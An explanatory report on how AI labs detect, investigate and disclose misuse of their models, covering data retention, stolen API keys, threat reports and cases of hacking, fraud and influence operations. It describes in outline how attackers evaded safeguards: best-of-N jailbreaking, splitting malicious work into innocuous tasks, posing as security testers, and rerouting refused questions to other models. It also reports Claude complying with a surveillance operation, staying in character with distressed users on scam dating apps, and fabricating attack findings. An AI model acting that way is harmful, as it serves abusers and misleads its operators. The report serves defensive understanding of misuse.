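The reasons for wanting this are mostly legitimate. A law firm has privileged documents, and a drug company has safety reports that only certain people may read. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* adds that a business that lets another company store its data may have to notify all its customers and change their contracts. Microsoft notes that some customers may have no right to let it store and read their prompts. As a customer itself, Microsoft reportedly restricted its employees' use of Fable 5 in June 2026 while its lawyers studied Anthropic's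 retention rule (TechRepublic, *Microsoft Restricts Claude Fable 5 Access Amid AI Safety Review*, 2026).

Automatic checks still work under ZDR, but only on individual requests as they arrive. OpenAI may block a suspicious request from a ZDR customer, but requests can no longer be compared over days or across accounts. Anthropic gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one gets through. Each attempt on its own may look like a clumsy question, and a romance scam is just as hard to spot from a single message.

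Human review is lost as well. Microsoft lets approved customers turn off storage and human review on Azure, and it concedes that detection "may be less accurate" as a result. Reports from outside also lose most of their value. Even if Martin learned which model the receptionist used and sent the lab an exact copy of the chat, the lab would have no record to compare it with.

Even 30 days is short for this kind of fraud. Martin spoke to the receptionist more than five weeks before he transferred any money. Under a 30-day rule, the lab or cloud host would have deleted the conversation before he knew he was a victim, unless something had flagged it. Flagged material can be kept for up to two years for Fable 5, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy*.

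Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six models, released between June and November 2026, that require at least 30 days' data retention by default. After customers objected, Anthropic announced a compromise called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. The customer stores the data in its own cloud account, Anthropic's software scans it for serious misuse, and the warnings go to the customer's staff rather than to Anthropic's. Anthropic planned to introduce it gradually from fall 2026 and has let eligible customers use zero data retention (ZDR) in the meantime. OpenAI introduced a similar policy a month before Anthropic's announcement, according to The Stack.

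Anthropic's argument for keeping data is reasonable, though it has not published a count of the attacks that stored data helped it find. The compromise should work well when an outsider steals a bank's credentials, because the bank gets the warning and wants to stop the thief. It is less reassuring when the abuser works for the customer, because the customer's own staff then decide whether to tell anyone outside, including the people under attack.

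### Why thieves want API keys

A thief with someone else's API key doesn't need to open an account. Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), lists three benefits of a stolen key, which it calls loot, compute and cover. The key is loot because brokers sell working keys to attackers and to fraudulent resellers, who use each one until it runs out. It provides compute because the attacker can run requests that are billed to someone else. It provides cover because the lab's records attribute every request to the key's owner.

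Suppose the API key belongs to a hospital. When the lab notices prompts about breaking into a shop's database, the account details lead to the hospital's billing department. The lab can't tell from the records alone whether the hospital is careless, has a criminal on its staff, or is a victim. If the lab cuts off the account, it could shut down a service that patients depend on, but if it waits, the shop may lose its data.

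In July 2024, Microsoft discovered that a group was using customers' stolen keys to reach OpenAI's models on Azure. That December, it sued ten unnamed people in federal court in Virginia. Its complaint described a program called de3u, which let people use the stolen keys to generate images with OpenAI's DALL-E. The court allowed Microsoft to seize a website the group used, and in February 2025 Microsoft named four of the defendants, who lived in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. OpenAI had built the image generator, but Microsoft ran the service, held the customer accounts and brought the case.

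### The 2026 cases

The most detailed recent case involves suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals companies' data and threatens to publish it. One French-speaking operator downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys that developers had left in the code. In several intrusions, the attackers also stole the target's AI keys, which Anthropic says they got from the target's software vendors.

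They used one of those keys for about three weeks to break into a French retail chain, probe an online identity service and continue their attack on a nonprofit they had already breached. The operator also used it to develop a shop for stolen payment cards, which posed as a French police website. The key's owner could have searched its own network and found no break-in, because the theft had happened at a supplier.

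A single French-speaking hacktivist, whom Anthropic labels GTG-50029, ran a month-long campaign on stolen keys in spring 2026. The hacktivist attacked European political parties, media outlets and think tanks, and the software companies that served them. A custom program searched publicly available software packages for exposed keys, tested them, and rotated among the ones that worked. This spread the attacker's requests among the key owners' legitimate traffic. The hacktivist got inside at least 14 of the 42 targets that Anthropic tracked. One theft yielded about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions.

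GTG-50021, a group of Russian and Ukrainian speakers, advertised cheap access to Claude but connected customers to a different model. The group also used its software to steal customers' Anthropic login details, which it sold to other resellers. A customer who complained to Anthropic about poor answers from Claude would have been reporting a conversation that never reached Anthropic.

Changing a password isn't always enough to keep attackers out. Software from another fake service in the same report stayed on the victim's computer and collected new login sessions, so the attackers could regain access after the victim or the lab had reset the account. A useful warning would include advice to clean the computer as well as replace the key.

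Anthropic says the keys in these cases came from its customers' systems and that the attackers did not break into Anthropic's own. These are its most notable cases, so they don't show how common key theft is, but they do show that an attacker can keep a stolen key working for weeks.

### Whom should the lab tell?

The French retail chain needed a warning most urgently, because attackers were inside its systems. The prompts would probably have identified it, because an attacker has to name a target or give its web address. The lab can also search the prompts for an address belonging to the victim, even if the victim has never been the lab's customer.

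The key's owner should hear about the theft next, or at the same time, because it can replace the key and look for other thefts. A lab that issued the key can disable it immediately. On Bedrock, the lab has to go through AWS, which controls the account. AWS sends questions about suspected abuse to the email address on the account and may suspend customers who don't answer. A company that never checks that mailbox could first learn of the theft when its product stops working.

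Disabling the key right away stops the thief from using it, but it also alerts the thief, and investigators may lose the chance to identify other targets. The lab also can't be certain that the key's owner is innocent. A sensible first message would give the owner the times and network addresses of the suspicious requests and ask whether they are familiar, without revealing who else is under attack. Since an intruder may be reading the company's email, a phone call to a known contact is safer.

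If the key leaked from a software vendor, the vendor also needs to know, because it may hold many other companies' keys. Other labs may be affected too. GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal, tricked an AI company's testing system into revealing keys from several labs, then attacked about 30 more AI companies in four days. If a lab had warned only its own customer, the other labs' keys would have stayed in use.

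In the ShinyHunters case, Anthropic says it banned the accounts and contacted authorities, industry partners and victims. A later section covers the separate rules for reports to the police.

### What the owner can see

The bill may be the owner's best clue. A company that usually spends $400 a month on a model should notice a $9,000 charge, though a patient thief can stay within the normal range. Other clues are requests made at 3 a.m., sent from an unfamiliar country, or sent to a model the company doesn't use. On Bedrock, thieves sometimes try to raise the account's usage limits, according to AWS's *Resource Hijacking*. Amazon's threat detection service, GuardDuty, looks for unusual use of language models.

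These records often show that something happened but not what. Foundry's logs leave out prompts and answers by default, according to Elastic's *Microsoft Foundry Integration*, and a company has to set up another Azure service to capture them. If it hasn't done so before the theft, it can't tell an investigator whom the thief attacked. Anthropic advises Foundry customers to keep at least 30 days of activity logs, which would cover most of the month that GTG-50029 was active.

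Logs also help only if companies monitor the right entries. InfoQ (2026) reported that when AWS introduced the retention settings for Fable 5, Bedrock logged changes to them under a different name from its usual activity. Companies whose alerts covered only the usual name would have missed an employee or intruder turning on data sharing.

Each response from Claude on Foundry comes with two request IDs, one from Anthropic and one from Azure. Customers who quote both make it easier for the two companies to find the same request. A customer who has saved the IDs can ask about a particular call, such as one made at 3:12 a.m., instead of reporting that "someone used our key".

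Some access rules make a stolen credential less useful. For Claude's Mythos models on Foundry, Anthropic tells customers to use login tokens, which typically expire after an hour, instead of permanent keys. Customers of GPT-6 Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work, have to list the network addresses they will use. A thief outside that network would also need to break into it.

### Models that run on private machines

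Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b or gpt-oss-20b. Even on Bedrock, AWS exempts these two models from its rule on keeping flagged traffic for abuse detection, though the rule covers OpenAI's other models.

When someone runs a model on a private computer, there is no traffic for a provider to keep. The user needs no account or API key, and the lab that trained the model never receives a prompt and can't ban the user or take back the copy. If the user rents a server, the hosting company has a customer name and a payment record but doesn't ordinarily inspect what the customer's programs write.

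If Elena's letters had come from such a model, Martin would have the same evidence, and his bank and the social network would have the same records. No lab or provider is watching how such a model is used, so only victims, attacked organizations and platforms like these can start a report.

Labs may still see part of an operation when the attacker combines models. GTG-50029's software, for example, compared findings from several models. But if a scammer moves entirely to a downloaded model, the lab no longer sees the activity and can't tell from its records whether the scammer switched models or gave up.

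## How do labs find abuse, and what do they disclose?

Even when abuse passes through a lab's own servers, someone at the lab has to notice it, investigate it and decide whom to tell. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, a web page about the team that investigates misuse of Claude, divides this work into six stages: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen and share.

### One investigation, from alert to publication

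Anthropic's September 2026 report follows one case through all of these stages, including the parts that went badly.

1. **Detect.** In May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. A classifier is a program that checks requests and answers for prohibited content. The applicants wanted to study changes to the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, that could help it spread and evade the immune system.

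2. **Investigate.** The classifier had blocked every exchange about the application, so the team could have closed the case. But the applicants planned to do the work at a military research institute, and investigators looked into where the request had come from. They found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. The platform sent its traffic through US servers and used a zero data retention service to hide the content.

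3. **Attribute.** The investigators linked the platform's users to several civilian and military institutions. Anthropic hasn't published the names of the institutions or countries. It says the scientists may have meant no harm and that identifying them could put them at risk.

4. **Disrupt.** Anthropic banned the accounts it had linked to the platform, and partners helped it take down the networks that relayed the traffic. The operator regained access within days. Within weeks, the operator was working from ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities.

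5. **Strengthen.** Anthropic says it is using the findings to improve its safeguards. Meanwhile, the platform's developer changed the software to send biology questions to other companies' more permissive models. Claude wrote much of that code, because the developer had described the task as a fix for excessive refusals.

6. **Share.** Anthropic told the other affected labs and government authorities at the end of its investigation in May. The public learned about the case in September.

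An operation that a lab says it "disrupted" may still be running. In its weapons cases, Anthropic defines the word as banning every account it could link to the actor. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to design a phone surveillance system for the state intelligence service. Anthropic's ban ended the design work, but the finished system stayed in operation because it ran on local models.

Labs often rely on users' mistakes to work out who they are. A group of Iranian propagandists hid their location with VPNs and foreign phone numbers but named their employers in their conversations with Claude. In other cases, investigators compare account records with public information about websites, companies and people. Anthropic usually says how confident it is in its conclusions. For example, it has only low confidence that a person who tried to recruit informants against Uyghur fighters in Syria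 was a contractor rather than someone working directly for a Chinese state agency.

### Where first alerts come from

Anthropic lists four ways it is first alerted to abuse: detection tools, its enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public material. The detection tools include classifiers, which are best at catching requests that are alarming on their own. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer, but its safeguards worked less consistently when the developer split the work into smaller tasks. A Russian buyer trying to evade European export controls was also hard to detect, because each request looked like routine purchasing.

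To catch users like these, investigators need to compare requests across sessions and accounts, which zero data retention rules out.

Some investigations start outside the lab's products. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes one that began with AI-generated posts on social media. The posts led investigators to a group of ChatGPT accounts and a website full of copied academic work.

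No lab appears to publish the share of its investigations that begin with an outside tip. The best evidence is Anthropic's September report, which explains how it found each of nine influence operations. Two began with tips. INPACT's All Eyes on Wagner project, which tracks the Russian mercenary group Wagner, alerted Anthropic to an operation in the Central African Republic and independently confirmed the identities of the people involved. The other tip came from OpenAI, after a user it had banned returned to its service, and led Anthropic to a political campaign in Kenya. Anthropic found the other seven operations through its own detection and investigations. It mentions no outside tip in any of its six weapons cases.

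Nine cases are too few for a reliable percentage, especially since Anthropic chose them for being notable. But both tips came from professional investigators who could describe an actor and its methods, rather than from victims or ordinary users.

### Public reports since February 2024

OpenAI published its first threat report, on misuse by state-affiliated actors, in February 2024. In May it published a report on covert influence operations. OpenAI's *An update on disrupting deceptive uses of AI* (2024) covered both subjects that October.

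OpenAI published *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* in February 2025 and reused the title for later collections of cases. The June 2025 edition had ten cases, including comment spam, deceptive job schemes and a scam that offered people fake online tasks. In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI wrote that it was increasingly finding people who used several AI models in one operation. It repeated the point in the February 2026 edition, with an example involving a Chinese influence operator.

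OpenAI used to publish a report roughly every four months, but it now releases shorter ones more often. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* covered two groups of accounts in June 2026, and the August report on Russia covered a single campaign. The latest, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, appeared on October 8 and covered two operations. Huo (2026) writes in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* that the October report provided information about activity that had not previously been attributed to Russia. Shorter reports should be more useful to other investigators if they come out while the accounts and websites are still active.

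Anthropic published threat reports in March, August and November 2025. Its next large collection of cases came ten months later, in September 2026. In between, it disclosed attempts to copy its models and released a statistical study of banned accounts. The September report is much broader than OpenAI's recent ones, covering hacking, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biology, conventional weapons and the copying of models.

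Google published an analysis in January 2025 and updated it that November in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025). Further editions followed in February and May 2026. Google Cloud's *Threat Intelligence* page lists a newer edition that also covers misuse of other companies' AI tools.

| Company | Public reports | Main subjects | Sources of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
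| OpenAI | About every four months from 2024, more often since mid-2026 | Influence operations, scams, hacking | ChatGPT accounts, partners, public material |
| Anthropic | Three in 2025, a study and a large collection in 2026 | Seven areas, from hacking to weapons | Claude accounts, partners, public material |
| Google | Two in 2025, at least three since | Hacking, phishing, malware, copying of models | Gemini accounts, investigations of break-ins, other research |
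| Microsoft | No comparable regular series | Stolen AI keys, hacking in general | Customer accounts, security research |

Google has an advantage because it owns Mandiant, which investigates break-ins for the organizations under attack. Google can sometimes see the victim's side of an attack as well as the attacker's use of its model, Gemini. It has also reported the first zero-day exploit that it believes an attacker developed with AI. A zero-day exploit uses a software flaw that the maker doesn't yet know about. Google says it may have prevented a large-scale attack by discovering the exploit first.

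Microsoft has disclosed abuse of its AI services mainly through its lawsuit over stolen API keys. Its security researchers also publish reports on hacking, whether or not AI is involved. In July 2026, they described attackers who used hotel WiFi to infect guests' devices. Two months later, Anthropic reported that a Russian espionage group had used the same method and run much of its operation with Claude. Anthropic could add information about the group's targets and its use of AI, but hotel guests already needed a warning about the WiFi attacks in July.

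### Indicators, victims and totals

Anthropic's September report lists web domains, network addresses, app package names and the identifiers of Telegram groups, which security teams can search for in their own records. It also includes indicators meant for different readers, such as features of the document templates and official vocabulary used by a Chinese operation that monitored religious leaders. Another lab could look for these in prompts, but a bank's security team couldn't do much with them.

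Anthropic doesn't publish everything it finds. It privately gave Apple and Google the details of app store accounts, and it offers the full list of sites in one fake-news network separately. OpenAI also shares traces privately, as it did after WhatsApp's tip about a scam network.

Indicators can be old by the time the public sees them. Anthropic observed one network address used by a group of deceptive dating apps in April 2026 but didn't publish it until September. A company could still search old logs for the address to find past contact with the group, but the address is less useful for blocking new activity because the group had five months to switch to another.

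The September report mostly mentions notifying only authorities and industry partners, except in the ShinyHunters case, where Anthropic says it contacted victims. Anthropic doesn't say whether anyone notified the 25,000 or more people who had talked with AI personas on the dating apps. OpenAI's recent reports mainly concern influence operations, which target a broad public, so there may be no specific victim to notify.

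The totals are also incomplete. Anthropic gives detailed counts for individual cases, such as 16 accounts banned in an Iranian surveillance investigation, but no total across all its investigations. OpenAI often refers to "clusters" of accounts. In a summary of its February findings, Google (2026) said it had disabled accounts associated with malicious activity. Readers can learn a lot about particular operations from these reports but can't add them up to learn how much abuse each company detected.

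Other large AI developers, including Meta, Mistral, xAI and the leading Chinese labs, don't appear to publish comparable case reports about abuse of their own models, but that doesn't mean no abuse occurs. Anthropic discovered that Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, had secretly forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days. One came from a user, probably linked to the Chinese military, who believed Kimi was analyzing surveillance footage of a particular person. The public knows about this request only because Moonshot forwarded it to Anthropic, which publishes threat reports.

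### A study of 832 banned accounts

Most threat reports describe a few memorable cases, but *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic found the accounts through automated safeguards and its own investigations. It banned others for similar activity during the same period, but the researchers chose these because there was enough detail to classify what the users had done.

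The researchers summarized each account's activity and matched it to ATT&CK, MITRE's catalog of attackers' techniques. This produced 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques. They then scored each account's risk from 0 to 100, based on how threatening the user appeared, how much the model had helped, and how much damage the activity had done or could do.

The score adds these components. Traditional risk formulas multiply them, so a zero for any component makes the total zero. Guru and colleagues wanted to avoid this because an inexperienced user with no harmful intent might accidentally create a program that spreads from computer to computer, and multiplying would score that risk as zero. The drawback is that the score measures how concerning a case is, not how much damage it caused or how likely the attack was to succeed.

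Of the 832 accounts, 560 (67.3%) used AI to develop malware. Nearly 65% used it to disguise files or information, for example to make malicious code harder to detect. Far fewer used it after breaking into a network. Only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, which means getting from one computer to others on the same network. These 54 accounts had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. The scoring method may explain part of that difference, since a live break-in will tend to score higher for impact than unused malware.

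The number of techniques an actor used was a poor guide to risk. Its correlation with the risk score was only 0.27, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The highest-scoring actor, a Chinese espionage group, used 30 techniques, but dozens of medium-risk users each used about as many. The group stood out because it used software that let Claude carry out many stages of an attack with little human help.

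The share of accounts that scored medium risk or higher rose from about 33% in the first half of the study period to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues think attackers are moving toward more dangerous uses of AI, but acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise.

### Why banned accounts can't show how common abuse is

Better detection could in principle account for the whole increase. Suppose the same 1,500 attackers use a model throughout the year, and 500 of them are medium risk or higher. In the first six months, the lab catches 10% of each group, or 100 low-risk attackers and 50 riskier ones, so one-third of the banned accounts are medium risk or higher.

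The lab then improves its tools for detecting live break-ins. In the next six months, it catches 25% of the riskier attackers but still 10% of the low-risk ones. It now bans 125 riskier accounts and 100 low-risk ones, so the riskier share of bans rises to 56% even though the attackers haven't changed.

These numbers are invented, and some evidence suggests a real shift. Account discovery, which attackers usually do once they are inside a system, became more common in the second half, while phishing and developing attack tools became less common. But a lab that got better at spotting live attacks would see a similar pattern. Anthropic has since adjusted its detectors to look for techniques associated with high scores, so a repeat of the study could find an even larger share of risky accounts because of better detection.

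Guru and colleagues also conclude that the number of attackers using AI is growing. They can't establish this from their sample, because it includes only accounts with enough detail to classify. To estimate how common abuse is, they would also need to know how many attackers went undetected and how many people used Claude.

The number of accounts also doesn't show how many people were involved. One person in Bangladesh used 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news, while a single account in one of Anthropic's biological cases served more than a dozen customers of a reseller. Attackers who use downloaded models don't appear in a lab's figures. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop in *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that she would have expected Chinese state hackers to build something in-house rather than use Claude. If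 other groups build their own tools, labs may see only the attackers who are careless or don't mind being caught.

### The 2025 espionage campaign

The campaign Saade was discussing is probably the best-known case of AI-enabled hacking. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group had broken into a handful of them.

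The attackers told Claude they worked for cybersecurity companies and were testing defenses. They also split the operation into technical tasks that each looked legitimate on its own. This worked until the sustained activity triggered Anthropic's detection systems.

- **Mid-September 2025:** Anthropic detected the operation and began investigating.
- **The next ten days:** Investigators mapped the operation and banned accounts as they found them. Anthropic notified affected organizations "as appropriate" and worked with authorities.
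- **November 13, 2025:** Anthropic published its findings, about two months after the first detection.

Anthropic had started contacting organizations during the investigation, so the targets may have been informed despite the delay before publication. It hasn't said how many it contacted, or how soon each one heard. Any target that Anthropic failed to identify would have had to wait for the public report, which gave it very little to search for.

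The main criticism was that the report included no indicators of compromise. Kevin Beaumont, a British cybersecurity researcher, pointed this out and added that companies could already detect the tools involved. "In terms of actionable intelligence, there's nothing in the report," he wrote. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains that indicators could have helped other victims recognize the same campaign.

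Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the company had shared indicators privately with technology companies, research labs and others with information-sharing agreements. That would have protected organizations connected to those partners, but a small company outside the group would have had no indicators to check its systems against. The attackers' heavy use of ordinary open-source tools may also have left fewer distinctive files to report, but it wouldn't have prevented Anthropic from publishing network addresses.

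Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the campaign but wanted more detail about how it worked. She argued that defenders would find it harder to prepare for the next attack without prompts, code samples and examples of failure. Anthropic did report that Claude had sometimes invented findings or claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, but it didn't publish enough for outsiders to judge how often.

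Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) reported that others doubted how independently Claude had acted. Anthropic estimated that AI had carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work. But Klein said the hardest part was building the software that controlled Claude, which people had done. The estimate describes the attack once it was running better than it describes all the work behind it.

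Klein also gave some of the evidence for attributing the campaign to China. The attackers' infrastructure and behavior overlapped with those of earlier Chinese groups, and their targets matched the likely interests of China's Ministry of State Security. The attackers mostly worked from 9 a.m. to 6 p.m., took weekends off and appeared inactive on a Chinese holiday. Klein said he had other evidence he couldn't disclose, so outsiders can't fully check the attribution.

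### Are threat reports publicity?

Daniel Card, a cybersecurity researcher, called the November report "marketing guff", according to a BleepingComputer article in the AI Incident Database. Labs can benefit from how they present these cases. Anthropic used that report to argue that the abilities that make Claude useful to attackers also make it crucial for defense. In September 2026, it used its biological cases to support identity checks and data retention, which some of its customers had resisted. It also accused several Chinese competitors of copying its models and said that one had given up on copying Fable because Fable's safeguards were too strong.

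But in the September report, Anthropic also admits facts that reflect badly on Claude. Claude complied with a Chinese state surveillance operation across many sessions. On the dating apps, it sometimes stayed in character after users disclosed serious illness or acute distress. Anthropic also published technical indicators for many of its cases and explained how attackers had organized their work, which answers much of the criticism from Beaumont and Easterly. Their criticism remains fair for the 2025 campaign, because the public report on it had no indicators.

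Security specialists have made some use of the reports. Verizon included results from the study of banned accounts in its 2026 Data Breach Investigations Report, according to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026). Malpedia, a malware reference library run by the German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE, lists the November 2025 report and 37 of the actor labels from September 2026. Analysts can use those labels to connect their own findings with Anthropic's. Guru and colleagues say that Anthropic is also discussing with MITRE how ATT&CK could cover attacks that AI carries out on its own.

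These examples show that specialists consider the information worth keeping and building on, but not that it has stopped an attack. No company appears to have publicly described using an indicator from one of Anthropic's reports to find an intruder, although companies rarely publicize such discoveries.

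## What do the influence and fraud cases show?

Some threat reports are detailed enough to trace an operation from the prompts to the people it reached. The six operations below come from reports that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2026. Two are scams run from Cambodia, one is a network of fake dating apps built in China, and three are influence operations, which are attempts to sway opinion or politics while hiding who is behind them.

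### Two scams from Cambodia

Martin's case is partly modeled on an Indonesian dating scam that OpenAI calls "Date Bait". The scammers used ChatGPT to write ads for an escort service called Klub Romantis, and paid to show them to men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. The ads led to a chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist and sent the men to the messaging app Telegram. There, workers used ChatGPT to write and translate messages pressing each man to pay for a series of "missions", such as helping a chosen woman win a competition. The scammers called the last and largest payment the "kill", and blocked each man once he had paid all he could.

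ChatGPT also helped run the business by translating between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers and writing daily reports that gave each target an estimated "kill" value. Some users were open about their work, for example giving their occupation as "scammer" when they asked for tax advice.

OpenAI banned a group of ChatGPT accounts and one API customer. It doesn't say how it first learned of the network, or whether anyone removed the ads or the Telegram accounts.

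The second scam, "False Witness", targeted people who had already lost money to fraud. The scammers invented at least six law firms that offered to recover the losses, then asked for fees in advance. They mostly used ChatGPT to translate messages, sometimes asking for "American English" or the style of a lawyer. They also had it make fake bar association membership cards.

These scammers interfered with the reporting of their crimes. They drafted confidentiality agreements to discourage victims from seeking outside help. One of their websites posed as the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, and its "file a complaint" button led to an impostor on Telegram. A victim who clicked it might have believed they were reporting the crime to the FBI. The FBI issued a public alert about the scheme in August 2025, six months before OpenAI published its account. At least one law firm that the scammers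 impersonated also warned the public.

### A network of fake dating apps

A China-based studio used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to pose as users on them, while advertising the service as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 AI personas that had talked with at least 25,000 people.

The studio also recruited real people, mainly to convince suspicious users who wanted a live video call or a social media contact. Even these workers got some of their messages from another AI model. A victim who sensibly asked for a video call to check a stranger's profile could have ended up more trusting as a result.

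Anthropic could count the people in these conversations because Claude took part in them. In Date Bait, human workers handled much of the conversation on Telegram, so OpenAI could see only what the workers pasted into ChatGPT. But Anthropic's figure is the number of people who chatted, and it doesn't show how many lost money. Anthropic gave details of the studio's app store accounts to Apple and Google, which were probably better able to see downloads and payments.

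### China's "cyber special operations"

In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user associated with Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who became prime minister that month. The plan included complaints to Japanese politicians from fake email accounts posing as foreign residents. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the user asked it to polish a progress report, which indicated that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT.

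Other reports from the same user described a much larger program of "cyber special operations" against critics of the Chinese Communist Party, involving 300 operators in one province, thousands of accounts and more than 300 foreign platforms. OpenAI couldn't confirm all of this, but it searched for a rare hashtag named in the Takaichi report and found it on X and other sites from late October.

Some of the tactics used abuse reporting to attack people. The user claimed that operators had posted insults at a dissident, Hui Bo, provoked him into arguing back and then filed thousands of complaints about his replies. The user also described fake reports backed by AI-generated screenshots, and forged US county court documents meant to make a platform remove content. When OpenAI checked in November 2025, X had restricted Hui's account, though OpenAI couldn't establish why. If the user's claims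 are accurate, a platform that automatically penalizes people after enough complaints could help the abuser.

### A Russian research center and seven fake journalists

OpenAI disclosed the other two operations on October 8, 2026. It called the Russian one "Dark Clark", after a fake persona, Mia Clark. The operators appeared to use this persona to control the Social Research Center, which presented itself as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America and India's relations with the region. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the center's Latin American staff seem to have worked in good faith, without knowing who employed them. Lautman (2026) reports in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* that OpenAI found more than 60 of the center's articles,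 many with original research.

Software that detects AI-generated text would have helped little against articles written by people. The operators mainly used ChatGPT for paperwork, especially reports to an unknown superior. They also used it to produce some fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, but in most cases OpenAI didn't see them create campaign material with its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told Huo that using AI as a shortcut "helped get them caught".

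One of the internal reports described a hoax in Peru. The operators said that in May 2026 they posed as education officials and told schools in Lima to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one such event took place. A Polish news site then covered the story, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning Bandera's supporters from entering the country.

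The Iranian operation, "Bogus Bylines", used seven fake journalist identities. Its operators had ChatGPT polish long articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran and draft pitches to editors. OpenAI identified almost 100 articles published under these names in about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. Antoniuk reports that one outlet had nearly two million Facebook followers. The operators also generated batches of social media comments, which attracted little response. OpenAI thought the activity looked like the work of a for-hire company, but it couldn't identify the company.

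### The six operations compared

In the table, "not stated" means that the lab's report doesn't give the information.

| Operation | What the AI did | Other tools | Who was told | What came down | Known effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date Bait | Ads, chat, translation, internal reports | Social media ads, Telegram, fake dating sites | Not stated | ChatGPT accounts, one API customer | Hundreds of targets at a time, if the scammers' figures are right |
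| False Witness | Translation, lawyers' messages, fake credentials | Fake law firm and FBI sites, ads, Telegram | Not stated | ChatGPT accounts | Thousands of dollars from individual victims, if the scammers' figures are right |
| Cyber special operations | Edited progress reports, refused to plan a smear campaign | Other AI models, fake social media accounts, offline harassment | Not stated | One ChatGPT account; almost 200 social media accounts, according to the user | Tiny audiences for most posts, possible harm to dissidents |
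| Dark Clark | Internal reports, some forgeries | Front research center, fake email address, news outlets | Authorities | ChatGPT accounts | News coverage, official denials, a politician's response |
| Bogus Bylines | Polished articles, pitches, comments | Fake journalists, real news sites | Authorities | ChatGPT accounts, author pages at one outlet | Almost 100 published articles |
| Dating apps | Built apps, played 4,700 personas | App stores, hired workers, another AI model | Apple and Google | The studio's use of Claude | At least 25,000 people in conversation |

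The labs' evidence is strongest on preparation. In another case from February 2026, OpenAI found ChatGPT users in China drafting emails that invited US officials and analysts to paid consultations, probably as a first step toward recruiting them. OpenAI couldn't tell whether the users had sent any of the emails. An email provider could have checked, just as a social network can count a post's views and a bank can see a payment.

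### One lab's ban removes one tool

Several of these operators had other AI models available. In one monthly report, the Chinese police user said that teams in the province had experimented with the open-weight models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5. No American lab could have cut off access to those models. Banning the ChatGPT account stopped the user from editing progress reports with it, but also ended OpenAI's view of the operation. OpenAI only learned that the Takaichi campaign had gone ahead because the user was still using ChatGPT two weeks after the refusal.

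Operators also combine models because each does a different job. A pro-Russian writer on African politics, whom OpenAI calls "No Bell", used ChatGPT for articles and asked it for prompts to use with Google's Gemini, which can make images. Claude wrote 1,500 image prompts for the fake-news producer in Bangladesh but couldn't create the pictures, so Anthropic thinks the producer used the prompts with another model.

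In July 2026, INPACT found invoices indicating that Politology, a Russian influence network with roots in the Wagner Group, had paid for ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions. Dark Clark's operators repeatedly asked ChatGPT about Politology and claimed credit for some activities that others had linked to it. But Lautman notes that OpenAI couldn't determine whether the same organization was behind Dark Clark and Politology, and that INPACT didn't connect the paid accounts to Dark Clark.

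Publishing details can help another lab recognize an operator who has changed models. In 2024, OpenAI disrupted an influence operation it called "A2Z". The following year, Anthropic exposed an operation that had used Claude, and OpenAI connected it to the same actor. OpenAI said Anthropic's detailed report had made the connection possible.

Even if every lab had banned these operations, they would have kept much of what they relied on, including Klub Romantis's ads and Telegram accounts and the Social Research Center's paid staff.

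### How to judge an influence operation

OpenAI and Anthropic both use the Breakout Scale, published by the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, to rate how far an operation has spread beyond its own accounts. The scale runs from 1 to 6, and the labs' recent cases include examples of categories 1 through 5.

| Category | How far the material spread | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fake accounts on one platform, with no real audience | Kenyan political tweets written with Claude |
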